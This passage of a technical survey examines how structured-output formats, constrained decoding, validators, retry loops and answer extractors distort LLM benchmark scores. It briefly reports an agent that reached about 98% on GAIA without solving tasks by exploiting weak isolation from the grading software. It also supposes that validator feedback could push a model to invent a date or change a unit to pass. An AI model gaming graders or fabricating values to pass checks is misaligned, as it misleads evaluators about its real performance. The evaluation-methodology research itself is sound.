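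The parser also affected the scores. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to extract the final answers. Kurt scored one set of their recorded last-letter answers in three ways, and accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. This 26-point range is far larger than the gaps between structured and unstructured output in Kurt's rerun.

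Tam and colleagues argued that parsing errors were not the main cause of the losses they found. For example, Llama-3-8B did much worse on the last-letter task with JSON even though it had almost no parsing errors. The argument is weaker for Claude 3 Haiku, whose mathematics score fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. They found parsing errors in 60% of its JSON answers on that task, which probably explains most of the fall.

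Castillo reproduced Kurt's result for Llama-3-8B, even after replacing the JSON baseline with plain text, but not for GPT-4o-mini. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% on shuffled objects in prose and 89.8% with an enforced schema. With three examples, the scores were 92.7% and 65.9%. On the other two tasks, the two formats scored about the same. Kurt was right that the original comparison was unfair, but a fairer one still showed a loss for GPT-4o-mini.

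### The request or the decoder

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when the decoder also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Enforcement raised the share of answers in the right format from 55.7% to 92.2%.

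Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant loss of accuracy, 36 already showed it when the prompt only asked for the format. Models typically wrote about 160 fewer tokens in a structured answer, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. A better sampling rule such as grammar-aligned decoding could recover only the smaller part of the accuracy loss.

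*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern on three models, including Qwen3-8B, which Lee and colleagues also tested. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b, and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the evidence that the decoder is the main cause therefore comes from Llama-3.1-8B, and the figure for gpt-oss-20b is noisy.

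Llama-3.1-8B did not lose accuracy everywhere. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared requested and enforced JSON for agents that take customers' orders, and found no significant change in accuracy for that model or for two larger ones. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found large gains on 14 extraction, function-calling and data-generation tasks. This table shows the accuracy of the content before and after enforcement in three of the studies:

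| Study | Model | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray, main suite | Qwen2.5-3B | 39.0% | 23.7% |
| Chavan, with XGrammar | Llama-3.2-1B | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| *When JSON Is Not Enough* | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 36.0% |
| *When JSON Is Not Enough* | Qwen3-30B | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| *When JSON Is Not Enough* | gpt-oss-120b | 83.0% | 81.3% |

Enforcement helps most when the model knows the answer but writes it in the wrong form. In one of Chavan's tasks, two models wrote prices on a receipt as text, such as `"4.98"` or `"$4.98"`, and scored zero for content. When the decoder forced them to write numbers, they scored 100%. In another of Chavan's successes, a one-billion-parameter model made both required function calls and earned full marks, but the body of the email it was supposed to send read only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scorer checked only that the required parameters were present,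 not what they contained. Chavan wrote the tasks by hand, and there are only 14, so a single task can move a model's average by seven points.

### Stronger commercial models

Lee and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, when the prompt requested a format. Enforcing JSON didn't harm them much either. But when the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points in mathematics. It began to fill the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", which is valid XML but not an answer. The team suspects that OpenAI trained the model for structured output in JSON and that the training did not carry over to other formats.

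Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that a model answering in a structured format loses accuracy when the task already takes most of its capacity. Fan asked models to answer 100 hard mathematics problems in a long JSON structure, but did not enforce it. Accuracy fell from 89.3% in free text to 88.7% in JSON for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 88.7% to 52.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 62.3% to 34.3% for GPT-4o-mini. A prose prompt that asked for the same details as the JSON lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains little of its fall.

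Most of Haiku's accuracy loss came from the token limit. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON answers were cut off. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so truncation does not explain its loss.

The result for Sonnet is less reliable than it looks. When Fan reran the longest schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in an earlier batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes on the provider's servers, because Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition mathematics, but this difference of seven problems out of 133 could be chance.

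Large schemas can cause trouble even when a task needs little reasoning. *ExtractBench* (2026) repeated 210 document extractions with the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The services rejected some schemas, and accuracy sometimes fell with the ones they accepted. No extraction with a 369-field schema for company filings produced valid output.

### Reasoning before the answer

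A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning can influence an answer only if it comes first. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, in JSON mode, put the `answer` field before the `reason` field in every response on the last-letter task, so the explanation could not affect the answer. A validator accepts the fields in either order, so the evaluator has to set the order in the prompt or the decoder.

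A schema with only an answer field can leave no room for reasoning. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text, 17.0% with an answer-only schema, and 58.7% after Fan added a reasoning field. The other models lost at most about five points under the answer-only schema, possibly because they could still write their working before the structured answer. When GPT-4o-mini was forced to submit its answer through a function call, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10% because in practice it wrote only the call's arguments.

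Ray tested the same remedy on four small models with enforced schemas. Adding a rationale field raised accuracy from 26.8% to 36.5%, while validity stayed close to 98%. The test had only 20 examples per task family, and Ray treats it as guidance for design. Fan's longest schema shows that more fields are not always better. For the parcel task, one short `reasoning` field before `carrier` would be a sensible start, though it could not help an agent that never opened the shipment records.

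### Packaging the answer afterwards

The model can solve the problem in free text and then convert the result to JSON. Ray calls this "reason free, constrain late". Tam and colleagues found that a separate conversion step gave nearly the same scores as free text for most models, though it introduced a few errors for Llama-3-8B.

The broadest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who let models answer freely and then asked them to reformat their answers in a second call. Compared with structured output in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before a single structured answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations but worsened it in 11. Two calls take more time and use roughly twice as many tokens.

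Fan asked for both steps in one response. This recovered about 80% of the accuracy Haiku had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) also avoids a second call. It leaves the decoder unconstrained until the model writes a trigger token, then applies the constraint.

In Ray's small study, delayed packaging reached 40.7% accuracy, compared with 26.8% for the answer-only schema, and every output was valid. Ray's calendar test does not add evidence for delayed packaging. Its "delayed packaging" result was produced by saving the JSON that the model had already written from the prompt alone in the required form, so its 91.5% score necessarily matches the prompt-only score.

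An agent that searches records over several steps has usually done much of its reasoning before it fills in the final schema. Single-response mathematics tests may therefore overstate how much accuracy agents lose to a schema. In a version of Fan's test that spread the work over two turns before submission, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini scored within a point of their free-text results, and GPT-4o scored within five points. But each tool call before the final answer can have its own schema, and the calendar errors occurred in such a call.

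### Valid objects with wrong values

Many structured answers require little reasoning, because the model only has to copy facts from a source into the right fields. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), by Singh, Khurdula and colleagues at the software company JigsawStack, measures how well models do this. It ranks 21 models, including the company's own, Interfaze-Beta.

Each task gives the model a text, a question and a schema. The texts are 5,000 sets of encyclopedia passages and transcripts of 209 scanned documents and 115 meeting recordings. The main measure, value accuracy, is the share of values in the reference answer that the model reproduces exactly and in the right place. An output that doesn't match the schema scores zero.

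The highest value accuracy was 83.0% on encyclopedia text, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. Schema compliance was much higher. On the encyclopedia text, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.9% of its answers. However, it got only 82.5% of the values right, and only 48.6% of its objects matched the reference completely. In a meeting about a product for people aged 15 to 35, one model wrote "25 to 35", an error no schema check would catch.

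Some of the gap probably comes from correct answers being marked wrong. "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American", and correct list items in a different order also score zero. In the paper's example, a model must return six values: the names and nationalities of two film directors, whether the nationalities match, and a free-text explanation of its reasoning. If the scorer applies exact matching to all six, a model that gets every fact right but words the explanation differently from the reference would score 83%.

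Singh and colleagues also tested whether enforcement closes the gap, using three models on the meeting transcripts. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points. Two models produced valid objects more often, but GPT-5.4's rate of valid output fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, even though enforcement is meant to guarantee validity.

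## Validation, repair and retries after generation

Many evaluators check answers after generation instead of constraining the decoder. They put the schema in the prompt and run a validator on the finished answer. If the answer fails, they send the model the error message and ask for another attempt. This method works whether or not the provider offers constrained decoding, and *Good-Enough Structured Generation* found that it can cover more real schemas than some constrained decoding engines do.

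A pipeline that constrains the decoder may still need a validator. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, notes that JSON Schema cannot express some useful checks, such as whether a stated count matches the length of a list. The decoder cannot enforce these checks, so a program has to run them afterwards.

### The retry loop

Verma's code follows the usual steps:

1. The prompt states the schema and asks for one JSON object, without code fences or explanation.
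2. The model writes its answer.
3. The validator parses the whole output and checks it.
4. If the output passes, the loop returns it and stops.
5. If the output fails, the code adds it to the conversation along with the validator's errors, and goes back to step 2. It does this up to three times.

If the parcel agent wrote `dhl` in lower case, the error would name the `carrier` field and list the four allowed values. That is usually enough for a model to correct the mistake.

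*Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026) tested validation and repair on medical records. Three models, with seven to nine billion parameters, each wrote structured treatment decisions for 320 clinical scenarios. At first, 89.0% of the 960 outputs met the schema. After up to three repairs, 99.0% did, and most of the repaired outputs needed only one extra call.

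Nearly all the first failures were values in the wrong notation. Some models wrote `BD`, an international abbreviation for "twice daily", where the schema allowed only the American `BID`. Others wrote `CPT_74140` where a billing system expects the bare number. Shen did not test whether the treatment decisions were medically correct, so the 99.0% measures only valid form.

### What lenient validators accept

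A strict validator accepts or rejects the output as the model wrote it. A lax one may first change the output to fit the schema. Pydantic, a widely used Python library, supports both, as its *Strict Mode* page describes. By default, it converts the string `'123'` to the number 123 when a field calls for an integer. In strict mode, it raises an error.

The table below shows four kinds of leniency applied to the parcel task. In the first row, the evaluator has declared `delivery_date` as a date in Pydantic. In the second, the schema forbids unlisted properties, and in the third, it gives each property a default.

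| Leniency | Agent's output | What the grader receives |
|---|---|---|
| Type coercion | `{"carrier": "DHL", "delivery_date": 0, "evidence": "shipments/4471"}` | A delivery date of 1 January 1970 |
| Removal of extra fields | The right answer, plus `"other_date": "2026-03-21"` | The right answer alone |
| Defaults | `{}` | The default carrier, date and evidence |
| JSON repair | `{"carrier": "DHL", "delivery_date": "2026-03-12", "evidence": "shipments/44` | A complete object that cites record 44 |

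A strict validator would reject all four outputs.

The first agent found no date and wrote 0. According to Pydantic's *Conversion Table*, lax mode accepts a number as a date if, counted as time since the start of 1970, it falls exactly on midnight, so 0 becomes 1 January 1970. Lax mode also turns `"no"` and `"off"` into false, and `true` into the integer 1. Strict mode rejects the number 0 as a date, but for JSON input it still accepts a timestamp written as a string, so `"0"` should pass.

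Coercion can also prevent correct answers from being marked wrong. In Chavan's receipt task, two models scored zero because they wrote prices as text. By default, Pydantic would have accepted `"4.98"` as a number, though not `"$4.98"`.

In the second row, the agent named two possible dates, but the grader sees only one. Pydantic ignores unlisted fields by default. Ajv, a JavaScript validator, can delete them when the schema forbids them, as Ajv's *Modifying data during validation* explains. Losing the second date does no harm if the program using the answer reads only `delivery_date`, but the grader gives the agent full credit for a date it offered as one of two possibilities.

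Defaults are riskier because they can supply the answer. Ajv's `useDefaults` option fills in missing properties from the schema, so an object that lacks a required property can still pass. If the schema made `DHL` the default carrier because most parcels go by DHL, an agent that submitted `{}` would get the carrier right. Another setting treats null and empty strings as missing, so defaults would also replace the blanks in the placeholder answer.

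Ajv's documentation warns that these options are non-standard and that results may depend on the order in which the validator evaluates the rules. Two evaluators could therefore apply the same schema to the same outputs and report different scores.

JSON repair happens before validation. PyPI's *A package to repair broken json strings* describes json_repair, a Python package that fixes missing quotation marks, commas and brackets, removes stray prose, and completes truncated values. Adding a missing brace at the end of a finished object is harmless. In the fourth row, however, the output broke off mid-value. If the repair closes the string and the object, the answer cites a different shipment, and no validator would detect the error. A related Rust package also fills in missing values "with sensible defaults", according to Docs.rs' *Crate llm_json*. An evaluator who uses any of these tools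 should keep the raw output and log every change.

### Why one validity rate is not enough

Verma studied how outputs fail when nothing but the prompt asks for a format. Nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions from two public datasets, one on general knowledge and one on company finances. Each run had three steps with a schema for each: identify the entities in the question, gather facts about them, and write the answer. Pydantic validated the outputs in its lax mode. The models made 3,997 attempts, of which 1,126 failed:

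| Reason for failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown code fence around the output | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text or list outside the length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Text that doesn't match the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| A copy of the schema instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value not on the list of allowed values | 8 | 0.7% |
| Other output that doesn't parse | 1 | 0.1% |

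The table has no wrong types, but lax mode would have converted many of those without an error.

Verma assigned the categories with a program that first searches the raw text for a code fence, prose before the JSON, or a copied schema. If it finds none of these, it uses the validator's error type. Each failure gets one label, so a fenced output with an overlong field counts only as fenced.

Verma checked the program by labelling failures by hand. The hand labels matched the program's on 140 of 144 failures when Verma could see the program's label, but on only 69 of another 100 when it was hidden. Verma traced none of the 31 disagreements to an error by the program, and 18 of them concerned length limits, which are hard to judge by eye. Still, Verma wrote the program and did all the labelling, so an independent check would be useful.

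Many of the fenced outputs also had other errors. When Verma removed the fences from the 681 outputs and validated them again, only 327 (48.0%) passed. The other 354 broke another rule, nearly always a length limit. The pass rate also depended on the model, at 90% for Claude Sonnet 5's fenced outputs but only 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The overall failure rate of 28.2% says little about any particular model, since Haiku produced 878 of the failures. Without it, the rate is 9.3%. Even models with similar rates can fail in different ways:

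| Model | Attempts that failed | Most common reason | Share of its failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.6% | Pattern mismatch | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Outside the length limits | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Copy of the schema | 72.5% |

These failures need different repairs. In one pattern failure, a GPT-5.6 model had to write an identifier for an entity named after a street address. It wrote `888_7th_avenue`, which is faithful to the name, but the pattern required a letter at the start. The obvious fix is to change the pattern or tell the model how to handle such names. GPT-4o needs a clearer instruction to fill in the schema instead of repeating it.

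For Sonnet 4.6, much of the problem was the schema. Several of its notes were 251 to 315 characters long, and the limit was 250. When Verma validated the same stored outputs against a schema with higher limits, the failure rate dropped from 15.7% to 5.6%.

A validity rate can also give the wrong impression of a new prompt. Haiku put a fence around 49.0% of its attempts with the original prompt and 25.0% with one that included examples. The share of attempts labelled as length failures rose from 14.4% to 22.7%, but after Verma added the length violations hidden inside fences, the figures were 37.8% and 36.9%. The drop in fencing is enough to explain the apparent rise, though the two samples used different mixes of questions and so do not show which prompt is better.

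Verma did not check whether the content of any output was correct, so the study does not report how often outputs were valid but wrong. A model that filled every field with plausible but incorrect values could have ranked first.

### What a retry loop selects for

The retry loop stops at the first valid output, so it fixes an answer's format but doesn't correct wrong values. In the parcel task, the answer with the wrong date, the one with placeholders and the one with two dates all pass validation on the first attempt. The loop sends back only the refusal and the correct answer in a code fence. The agent may then resubmit the correct answer without the fence and get the credit it missed. It may also replace the refusal with `unknown` and two empty strings, which would turn a visible failure into a wrong answer that passes validation.

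A simple model shows the general effect. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt is valid, and *r* the chance that it is both valid and right. If the attempts are independent and the loop allows *n* of them, then

P(valid) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

P(valid and right) = (r / q) · [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

More attempts raise both the probability of a valid output (*q*) and the probability of one that is valid and right (*r*), but the share of valid outputs that are right stays at *r/q*. In Ray's figures for JSON requested in the prompt, *q* was 0.615 and *r* was 0.120. With four attempts, validity would rise to 97.8% and the share of outputs that are valid and right to 19.1%, but the share that are valid but wrong would rise from 49.5% to 78.7%. The actual gains would probably be smaller, because a model that fails on a problem once is more likely to fail on it again.

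Retrying without an error message is the same as sampling freely and discarding invalid outputs, so it avoids the distortion that masking causes. But valid answers can be rare. In the DPD example, only about one attempt in ten is valid, so an agent limited to four attempts would get no valid answer about two times in three. If the evaluator has set the sampling temperature to zero, a repeated request will tend to produce the same invalid output.

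An error message can break that repetition, but it can also lead the model to change the content. An agent that found no delivery date and wrote null would learn that the field must hold a string, and it could comply by inventing a date. Shen's schema creates similar pressure. Its fields for whether the model checked for allergies and drug interactions accept only true, so a model that missed a check has no valid way to report it. If it answered false, it would be asked to correct the field, though Shen reports no case of this.

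One of Shen's ten unrepaired outputs gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, which was not on the list of allowed units. If the model had changed the unit to `mg`, the output would have passed validation with a different dose.

The error message can also omit the real problem. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts in Verma's study had a fence, so the validator reported only that the text was not JSON. On the second attempt, 240 passed, and 451 eventually did. The other 24 ended on a length violation. Their first attempts had already exceeded the same limit, but the fence kept the validator from reporting it. Verma suggests removing the fence before composing the error message, though nobody has tested whether this would help.

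It is also unclear how much of the improvement, if any, comes from the error message, since Verma did not test retries without one. *Failing to Explore* (2026), which tests models on interactive search tasks, reports that silent retries worked better, because models often repeated an invalid query after seeing the error. But the models first had up to 20 silent retries per episode and saw an error message only if they kept failing, so the messages were used on the harder cases.

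### Extra attempts and fair comparison

Retries also give some agents more attempts than others. In Verma's pipeline, a run needs at least three attempts, one for each step. On the general-knowledge questions, Claude Opus 4.8 used 3.04 attempts on average and Haiku used 7.96. A table of completion rates would show 100% for Opus and 86% for Haiku, which hides most of that difference.

In CLAIMDB, the agent must label each claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable. Some of the models tested had constrained decoding and always returned one of the three labels. Others ran through agent software that asked the model to submit its answer by calling a particular tool, but the model could ignore this instruction. Theologitis and colleagues reran the test whenever such a model broke the schema. They say this affected a small fraction of cases and usually took one or two reruns.

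Their reason was fairness. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, a model that always returns a valid label scores about 33% by guessing, while a model without that guarantee can score zero on an answer it got right because its output is invalid. They wanted to measure reasoning over large data rather than how well each vendor supports structured output.

Rerunning sessions that end in a malformed answer is sensible for the evaluation's purpose, but it may favor the models that get the reruns. A model that loses track of a long database session may be more likely to submit something malformed, and the rule then lets it start over. An equally lost model with constrained decoding has to submit a label, which is probably wrong. An evaluator could reduce this advantage by keeping the original session and asking again only for the final answer. Reporting each model's number of reruns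 and its score on first attempts alone would also help.

### When to be strict

The case for strict validation is that other software has to use the output. A billing system that expects `74140` may reject `CPT_74140`, even though a clerk would understand it, and Shen notes that one such error can make an otherwise accurate decision unusable. A test of whether an agent can be connected to an existing system should apply that system's rules and allow the same number of retries as the product will.

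The case for leniency is that format errors can hide what a model is able to do. None of Haiku's 475 first attempts was valid, but 261 of them (55%) would have passed without the code fence. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find the answer learns very little from the 0% validity rate. It then makes sense to strip fences, and perhaps to look for the answer in surrounding prose, as long as every model gets the same treatment and the repairs never supply a value, such as a missing carrier.

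Strictness has another consequence in training, where a zero for malformed output also shapes what the model learns.

Evaluators who need both measurements can often get them from one set of runs by saving the raw outputs and validating them under each set of rules. Verma did this for the fences and the length limits. The method works best for first attempts, because a more lenient validator would have stopped some retry loops earlier, and in a multi-step task the agent would then have carried a different answer into the next step.

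## Extracting and matching answers written as text

Many graders have to find the answer in prose. Some benchmarks let the agent reply freely, and even a valid JSON object can hold its answer in a free-text field. For example, the parcel agent could put a whole sentence in `delivery_date`, and the grader would have to extract the date.

Programs usually extract answers from text with regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe the text to look for. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) describe a typical extractor in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, where they used it to test 53 models on simple arithmetic. They told each model to put its answer in `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX command that draws a frame. The code looks first for a box, then for a phrase such as "The answer is", then for an answer in code blocks and other Markdown. If these all fail, it applies task-specific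 rules. It also checks that it hasn't extracted part of the question, which could easily happen when a model repeats a list before sorting it.

Srivastava and colleagues report that extraction succeeds 98.7% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the remaining errors more often mark correct answers wrong or wrong answers correct.

### One date, four steps

Errors at any step from extraction to comparison can make the grader accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. In the table below, the parcel arrived on 12 March 2026, and the grader parses numeric dates month first, the American order.

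| Step | Right answer missed | Wrong answer credited |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: take the text after the first "Final answer:" | "My answer: 12 March 2026" | "Final answer: 12 March 2026. Correction: it was 21 March." |
| Fallback: take the last date in the reply | "It arrived on 12 March 2026. The invoice followed on 14 March 2026." | "It arrived on 21 March 2026, not on 12 March 2026." |
| Normalisation: rewrite numeric dates | A European agent writes `12/03/2026`, and the grader reads 3 December | A European agent writes `03/12/2026`, meaning 3 December, and the grader reads 12 March |
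| Comparison: check that the reference occurs in the extracted text | "the twelfth of March 2026" | "any day except 12 March 2026" |

Loosening a rule to accept the answers in the middle column usually makes it accept more of those in the right column too. Negation, in the last row, is a known weakness of string matching. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes checks for negation and for whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer, and it gave at least one benchmark zero on both.

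### How often regexes miss right answers

The broadest measurements come from Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They ran 36 open-weight models on 15 benchmarks and told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A regex extracted whatever came after that phrase. They used a large model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, to judge every response and treated its judgments as the true labels. Human annotators agreed with it 97.5% of the time.

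This table shows how often the regex found no usable answer. GPQA has multiple-choice science questions, SQuAD-v2 has questions about a given passage, and the other two have school and competition mathematics problems.

| Model | GPQA | SQuAD-v2 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-2 135M | 97.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 25.2% | 9.8% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.4% | 0.3% | 25.4% | 92.1% |
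| Gemma-3 27B | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 51.1% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 15.8% |

Larger models generally kept to the format better, but Llama-3 70B was far worse at this on mathematics than the smaller Llama-3 model. Parsing failures alone lowered its accuracy on MATH by 71.5 points, which means that more than three quarters of its unparseable responses were right. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam, the regex failed on every response, so the model scored zero even though it had solved a third of the problems according to the labels. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, so some failures on hard problems may be responses cut off before they were finished.

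A model can also follow the format and still lose points when its answer is compared with the reference. For multiple-choice questions, the grader required an exact match with the correct letter. Qwen-3 32B lost only 0.5 points to parsing failures but 23.3 to matching errors, and it fell about 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models. Gemma-3 27B lost almost nothing. An exact match would reject `B) Paris` where the reference is `B`, so a model's rank can depend on small differences in how it writes its answers.

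For questions about a passage, the grader used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In its usual form, the score is

F = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

With a pass mark of 0.5, word-overlap F1 can fail a correct answer to the parcel task and pass a wrong one. The score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the answer and the reference. The reference, "12 March 2026", has three words. The correct answer "DHL delivered the parcel to the front desk on 12 March 2026" has twelve words, including all three from the reference, so it scores 6/15, or 0.40, and fails. The wrong date "21 March 2026" shares two words with the reference, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67, and passes. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that verbose answers were a common cause of missed credit. Gemma-3 27B had practically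 no parsing failures on these benchmarks but lost 28.7 points in matching.

The reported figures for matching are missed credit (correct answers marked wrong) minus false credit (wrong answers marked correct). In a few cases, false credit was larger. Apertus 8B, for example, scored 5.8 points higher on GPQA with the regex than with the labels.

As a replacement, they trained a small classifier with 210 million parameters to judge whether a response matches the reference. It agreed with Nemotron's labels on 97.7% of multiple-choice responses, compared with 88.8% for the regex. When they used it only where the regex had found no answer, agreement rose to just 90.5%, because this left the matching errors in place, and those were the bigger problem. The classifier was also trained on labels from Nemotron, which gives it some advantage in this test.

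### Numbers and mathematical expressions

Numbers look easy to compare, but their format depends on the language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that translators had put into ten languages. Their first results came from an extractor published on Kaggle, a data-science website. It works as follows:

1. Find the answer phrase for the language, such as "Answer", and discard everything up to its last occurrence. If the phrase is missing, return an empty string.
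2. Delete all commas.
3. Take the last number, where a number is a run of digits that may include one full stop.
4. If the number contains a full stop, delete any zeros at the end, and then the full stop if nothing follows it.

These rules turn the English `1,200.00` into 1200, as intended. Applied to other text, they give strange results:

| Text after the answer phrase | Intended value | Extracted value |
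|---|---|---|
| `2.000`, in French or German | 2000 | 2 |
| `12,5`, in French or German | 12.5 | 125 |
| `1 200`, with a space for thousands | 1200 | 200 |
| `-5` | −5 | 5 |
| `3/4` | 0.75 | 4 |

Most such errors cause correct answers to be marked wrong, because the garbled number is unlikely to equal the reference. But if the reference is 2, an agent that answers two thousand in the French style, "2 000", is marked correct.

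GPT5 at first scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Adding the French number format to the extractor raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting mistranslated questions added another 8.4. After the same corrections in English, the gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. Anyone relying on the first scores would have concluded that GPT5 reasons much worse in French. Bengali had a similar problem because some models wrote their answers in Bengali numerals. Gemma3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after Peter and colleagues fixed the questions and the extraction.

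Their new extractor takes the last number anywhere in the response and drops two zeros after a comma or full stop, assuming they are cents. They warn that it's still easy to construct cases where it fails, and that anyone using it for another task should revise it.

Harder mathematics needs symbolic comparison, which parses both answers as expressions and checks whether they are equal. It can recognise that `1/2`, `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}` are the same number. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested several rule-based verifiers of mathematical answers on responses from one reasoning model. Nearly every answer that the Qwen-Math Verifier accepted was correct (precision of 1.00 to two decimals), but it rejected between 5% and 14% of the correct answers across four datasets (recall of 0.86 to 0.95).

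Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Math-Verify, a symbolic library from Hugging Face. After successful parsing, Gemma-3 27B lost only 0.6 points to matching errors on GSM8K, where answers are whole numbers, but 27.0 points on MATH. The loss on MATH also depends on the text the regex extracted, so it doesn't measure Math-Verify alone.

Symbolic comparison can give false credit when the form of the answer matters. If the task is to simplify 6/8, an agent that returns 6/8 unchanged is marked correct because its answer equals the reference, 3/4.

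### Normalisation

A grader that normalises text too little marks correct answers wrong over trivial differences. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports such a bug in its grading of ClimaQA, a set of climate questions. Some reference terms ended in a stray comma, and the normaliser removed several punctuation marks but not commas, so the grader rejected "evaporation" when the key was "evaporation,". The fix removed only a comma at the end of an answer or reference, and 32 more responses received credit.

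The study compared system prompts, and its main result changed little, from a difference of −0.7 points to −0.6, presumably because the bug affected all the prompts about equally. A grader error distorts a comparison most when one side triggers it more often, as with the Llama and Qwen models above.

Too much normalisation makes different answers identical. GAIA is a benchmark of real-world questions that call for web research and other tools, and *Memento* (2025) describes its metric as an exact match after four changes: converting to lower case, removing punctuation, removing articles, and tidying spaces. If a program applies these rules to every answer, it creates collisions such as these:

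| Reference | Wrong answer | Both become |
|---|---|---|
| `1.5` | `15` | `15` |
| `-40` | `40` | `40` |
| `C++` | `C#` | `c` |
| `hepatitis A` | `hepatitis` | `hepatitis` |
| `A` | no answer | an empty string |

In the last row, the normaliser treats the letter as an article and deletes it, leaving an empty reference. If an extractor returns an empty string when it finds nothing, as the Kaggle function does, the two strings would match and the agent would get credit for a missing answer.

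These examples are constructed, and a scorer can avoid several of them by treating numbers separately. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses different rules for numbers, lists and strings in its GAIA implementation. If they all fail, a language model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. This reduces the number of correct answers marked wrong, but the model checks only answers that the rules rejected, so it can't correct a wrong answer that they accepted.

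It is unclear how often collisions affect published GAIA scores. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent that scored about 98% on GAIA without solving any tasks. The researchers mainly blamed a lack of isolation between the agents and the software that tests them, so the score does not measure the harm from normalisation.

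### What to do with unparseable answers

When the extractor finds no answer, the evaluator must decide how to count the question. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions with ten options each, and the grader marks 60 answers right and 20 wrong but cannot parse the other 20.

| Treatment of the 20 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Drop them | 60 / 80 | 75% |
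| Choose an option at random | (60 + 20 × 1/10) / 100 | 62% on average |

The agent's real accuracy could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of the unparseable answers were right. The choice of rule can also change a ranking. A second agent that gave 100 parseable answers and got 70 right would lose to the first if the evaluator dropped unparseable answers, but win under either of the other rules.

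In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical formulas and to construct counterexamples, then tested it on a third task, choosing which of six conclusions follow from some premises. Its score on that task fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because fewer responses selected any conclusion. The share that did fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses fell only from 37.7% to 35.0%. Many of the other responses copied out the six conclusions or repeated themselves without choosing, so the overall score made a failure to answer look like a loss of reasoning ability.

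Both measurements are useful, as with strict and lenient validation. The first reflects what a user would get, and the second shows that the problem is in the form of the response. Dropping unparseable answers without reporting how many there were would have hidden almost all of the change.

Dropping a failed query is easier to justify when the agent didn't cause the failure, as with an outage at the model's provider. Even then, *Scientific Agents* notes that accuracy on completed queries measures something different from end-to-end success, and that agents that complete different queries are compared on different problems. If an agent tends to fail on hard queries, dropping them makes its test easier.

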